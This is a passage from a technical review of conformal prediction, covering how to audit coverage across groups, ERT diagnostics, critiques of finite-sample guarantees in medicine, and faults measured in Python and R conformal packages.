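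Their abstract says that population-wide calibration under-covered high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target, but elsewhere the paper gives a failure rate of 44 per cent for this method, which would be about 30 of 68, and 71 per cent for separate thresholds. The 57 probably counts combinations in which at least one of the two methods failed.

An auditor who reports the worst group's coverage can calculate how low it would be by chance. Boruah (2026), in *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, simulates the number of covered cases in each group, using the real group sizes and the method's overall coverage, and records the lowest group coverage. The average over 40,000 simulations is the worst-group coverage to expect if true coverage is the same in every group.

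Boruah applied this to five datasets, each divided into four groups by predicted value. On the smallest, with 88 test cases, the shortfall expected from chance alone was 6 to 10 points, compared with about 1 point on the two largest. For the Mondrian method, which calibrates each group separately, chance accounted for 65 per cent of the observed shortfall on the smallest dataset. The correction overturned two conclusions of an earlier study by Boruah, but split conformal prediction still failed on four of the five datasets.

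The Mondrian method passed on all five under a lenient criterion, which counted a failure only if coverage fell significantly short in more than half of 50 random splits. When Boruah divided each group in two, the method failed on three of the five. These failures do not contradict its guarantee, which applies only to the groups used for calibration.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for many tests, divides the accepted overall error rate by the number of tests. With 20 groups of 900 cases each and an overall error rate of 5 per cent, the audit flags a group only if its coverage is below about 87.2 per cent. With 2,000 cells of 75 cases each, it flags a cell only if its coverage is 72 per cent or lower, and it misses more than nine in ten of the cells whose true coverage is 80 per cent.

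The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to a chosen level r. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most jr/m, and flags the first j groups. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) adds a tolerance, so the audit flags only differences larger than an agreed size. Without a tolerance, a very large audit would flag shortfalls too small to matter.

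The simulations in that paper use groups that do not overlap. Overlapping groups share test cases, so their results are correlated. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead resamples the test data to calculate confidence bounds that, in large samples, hold for all the groups at once. It also rescales the bounds so that they remain useful for small groups, which loosens them for the largest groups.

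### Turning coverage into a prediction task

A list of groups may omit the inputs where coverage is worst. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) look for such inputs by training a classifier to predict whether each prediction set contains the true answer. If coverage is 90 per cent at every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90 per cent chance. If one does better on cases outside its training data, coverage must vary with the input.

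The excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) is the loss from always predicting the target coverage, 1 − α, minus the classifier's loss. In the recommended version, the classifier only has to predict whether coverage at an input is above or below the target. Let Z be 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. A case contributes Z − (1 − α) if the classifier predicts coverage above the target, and (1 − α) − Z if it predicts coverage below. The average of these contributions estimates the mean absolute coverage error, E|p(X) − (1 − α)|, where p(X) is the coverage at input X.

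In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, a classifier that separates them perfectly gives an average error of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.128, or 12.8 percentage points. A worse classifier gives a lower figure. Apart from sampling error, the estimate never exceeds the true value as long as the classifier is evaluated on cases it wasn't trained on, which cross-validation ensures.

Braun and colleagues compared this measure with older ones on synthetic data with eight features, only one of which affected the noise. The standard sets all had the same width, so their coverage varied. The ideal sets had exactly 90 per cent coverage at every input. The table gives the results with 1,500 test cases.

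| Measure | Standard sets | Ideal sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute coverage error, true value | 9.8 points | 0 |
| The same error, estimated by ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average coverage error across clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Lowest coverage in any slab | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The cluster measures missed the problem because automatic clustering on eight features mixed quiet and noisy inputs. This result doesn't count against groups that the user has chosen for a reason. A slab contains all inputs for which some weighted sum of the features falls within a range. The slab measure searches many slabs for the lowest coverage, so it finds chance shortfalls even in ideal prediction sets. In this test, its coverage estimate was still too low with 50,000 cases.

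Two other common measures are also misleading. Grouping cases by the size of their prediction sets is uninformative if all the sets have the same size. Grouping them by the true answer makes valid sets look bad, because a valid interval is most likely to miss extreme answers.

A low ERT is reassuring only if the classifier is good. On eight real datasets, the clustering approach found on average 34 per cent of the largest error that any classifier found, while LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, found 69 per cent. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default.

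They then used ERT to compare 13 conformal methods on 12 datasets, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. The next table shows five of these methods on the six datasets where the answer is a single number. The figures are plain averages of the published results, and widths are relative to those for absolute errors.

| Score | Estimated coverage error | Relative width |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 7.2 points | 1.00 |
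| Error divided by estimated noise | 2.8 points | 0.99 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 5.4 points | 0.97 |
| Estimated density of the answer | 4.4 points | 0.90 |
| C-PCP, which compares the answer's score with those of simulated answers | 3.7 points | 1.29 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that better conditional coverage often requires larger sets. This is true of C-PCP, but dividing the error by the estimated noise gave the lowest average error without making the sets wider. The benchmark did not include BatchGCP, BatchMVP or conditional calibration, so it cannot be used to compare adapting the threshold with choosing a better score.

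### The medical critique

Medical researchers often have few labelled cases, so a coverage guarantee that holds for any calibration set size appeals to them. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, whereas a hospital typically calibrates once and may have drawn an unlucky set.

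The test used images of nine types of colon tissue and a coverage target of 90 per cent. With 10 calibration images, 19 per cent of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85 per cent, close to the 20 per cent (0.85¹⁰) predicted by the Beta formula. The formula gives about 11 per cent for 50 images and less than 2 per cent for 200.

One reply is to use a sample-conditional guarantee, which holds with high probability for the calibration set at hand. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* proposes a modified threshold that gives such a guarantee. Kladny and colleagues answer that these guarantees become useful only with large calibration sets. The Beta formula supports their view, since 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence requires at least 29 calibration points (0.9²⁹ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05). With exactly 29 points, the threshold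 is the largest score and average coverage is 96.7 per cent, so the patients are better protected but their prediction sets are larger than a 90 per cent target requires.

Another approach is to get more calibration points from the same data. Zhong and colleagues pooled scores from ten folds, using for each fold a model that had not been trained on its patients. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group and forecast horizon from about 17 to 78. For patients with severe symptoms and a 95 per cent target, coverage rose from 72.5 to 95.0 per cent, while the prediction sets became about twice as wide. The proven bound for pooled scores is close to 1 − 2α, so the measured coverage exceeds the guarantee. Pooling was not enough for the rarest combinations of patient characteristics. Carriers of a genetic risk factor who also had severe symptoms had only about 12 calibration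 visits, and their coverage stayed near 91 per cent.

Prediction sets with the right coverage can still be too large to guide a decision. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels several experts gave the same cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often also included unlikely ones.

Several methods can make the sets more useful, but each changes what the user gets. Zhong and colleagues found that a joint band for 26 biomarkers was too wide for clinical use, and suggested covering only the measurements a clinician needs, such as two cognitive scores. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) fixes the size of the set and lets the coverage level depend on the data. A hospital can also refer patients with ambiguous sets for further tests.

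Overall coverage can hide a higher error rate among the cases that are not referred. A set with every possible answer is never wrong, so all the misses fall among the other sets. If overall coverage is 90 per cent and half of the sets contain every answer, coverage in the other half is only 80 per cent. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) addresses this problem by controlling the error rate among the sets that the analyst reports.

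Even a small prediction set does not determine what a doctor should do. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. A doctor can weigh a calibrated probability for each diagnosis against the harm of each mistake, but a set does not show how likely each diagnosis in it is.

### How common failures show

| Failure | How it shows |
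|---|---|
| Groups chosen after seeing the results | Large shortfalls that shrink or disappear on fresh data |
| Calibration data reused for tuning | Coverage below the target on fresh data from the same source |
| Distribution shift | Coverage on target for old held-out data but not for recent cases or a new site |
| Wrong handling of ties | Many scores exactly at the threshold, and a large change in coverage when the method excludes them |
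| Group too small to calibrate | A finite threshold from fewer than nine points at a 90 per cent target, with coverage near n/(n + 1) |

An auditor can search one half of the test data for badly covered groups, then measure those groups' coverage on the other half.

Reusing calibration data for tuning breaks exchangeability, but the resulting loss of coverage may be small. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds this loss by two terms, one of which depends on the range of parameter settings the user searches. The loss was small when Liu and colleagues tuned SpeedCP this way, but SpeedCP has only two parameters to tune, so a search over many models may lose more coverage.

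A random hold-out from the original data cannot reveal a later change in the population. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere also needs to check the same-distribution assumption, which *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* calls critical. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a second model to estimate where the original classifier is reliable. Cut-offs on this estimate define overlapping groups, and the method applies conditional calibration to them.

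When a group has too few points for a finite threshold, the programmer may substitute the largest score because an infinite interval looks useless. This substitution is often why coverage fails in small groups. Zhong and colleagues made it deliberately. Coverage in their separately calibrated groups closely followed the formula k/(n + 1), and fell to about 60 per cent in groups with a single calibration point.

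### Errors in conformal software

Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, tested 13 Python and R packages, mostly on independent data, where the standard guarantee must hold. He found about 30 faults. Fifteen lowered coverage, or put a bound on some other risk below its stated level, without raising an error or warning. The table gives examples for a 90 per cent target.

| Package | Fault | Measured coverage |
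|---|---|---|
| statsforecast and mlforecast | By default, an uncorrected quantile of only two past errors | 63–65% |
| Darts | The largest error in place of an infinite threshold | 75% with three calibration points |
| TorchCP, SAPS score without randomisation | Different scores for the top label in calibration and prediction | 36% and 2.5% in two tests |
| TorchCP, CQR-R | A correction of almost zero | 57.6% |
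| PUNCC, APS and RAPS scores | No set larger than the number of cases in the same call | 45% with one case per call |
| crepes, one way of estimating noise | Each calibration point counted as its own neighbour | 83.6% with five neighbours |
| conformal-tights | No conformal step below 1,414 training rows | 80.6% with 300 rows |

The crepes package also had a fault that affected group-conditional coverage. If a group had no calibration points, the package gave new cases from that group the interval [0, 0], although the only valid interval was the whole real line.

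The basic split conformal routines of MAPIE, crepes, PUNCC and TorchCP reached their target coverage in every test. The Mondrian regressors and classifiers in crepes did too, except when a group was empty. Most faults were in optional settings, newer modules and time-series methods.

Some faults appear only when a method is tested under the conditions it was designed for. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its level after every answer to keep the long-run miss rate near the target even when the data drift. MAPIE restricts this level to between 0 and 1, a restriction the original algorithm doesn't have. The miss rate was 10.1 per cent on independent data, so a test on such data alone would have missed the fault. On three drifting sequences, the rate ranged from 13.7 to 33.4 per cent, above the theorem's limit of 10.6 per cent.

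Manokhin wrote pyconformal as an alternative to these packages, so he has an interest in finding faults in them. But he examined five of the packages module by module, traced each fault in those five to a line of code, and published scripts that reproduce it. The results apply to the versions available in late November 2026.

Users can check their own software by drawing nine calibration scores and one new score from the same continuous distribution, repeating this 10,000 times, and counting how often the new score is at or below the threshold. Correct software gives 90 per cent, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Software that uses an ordinary 90 per cent quantile gives about 83 per cent. With eight calibration scores, the software should return an infinite threshold or an error. Running the same test cases one at a time and then as a batch should give identical prediction sets,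 unless the method is randomised.
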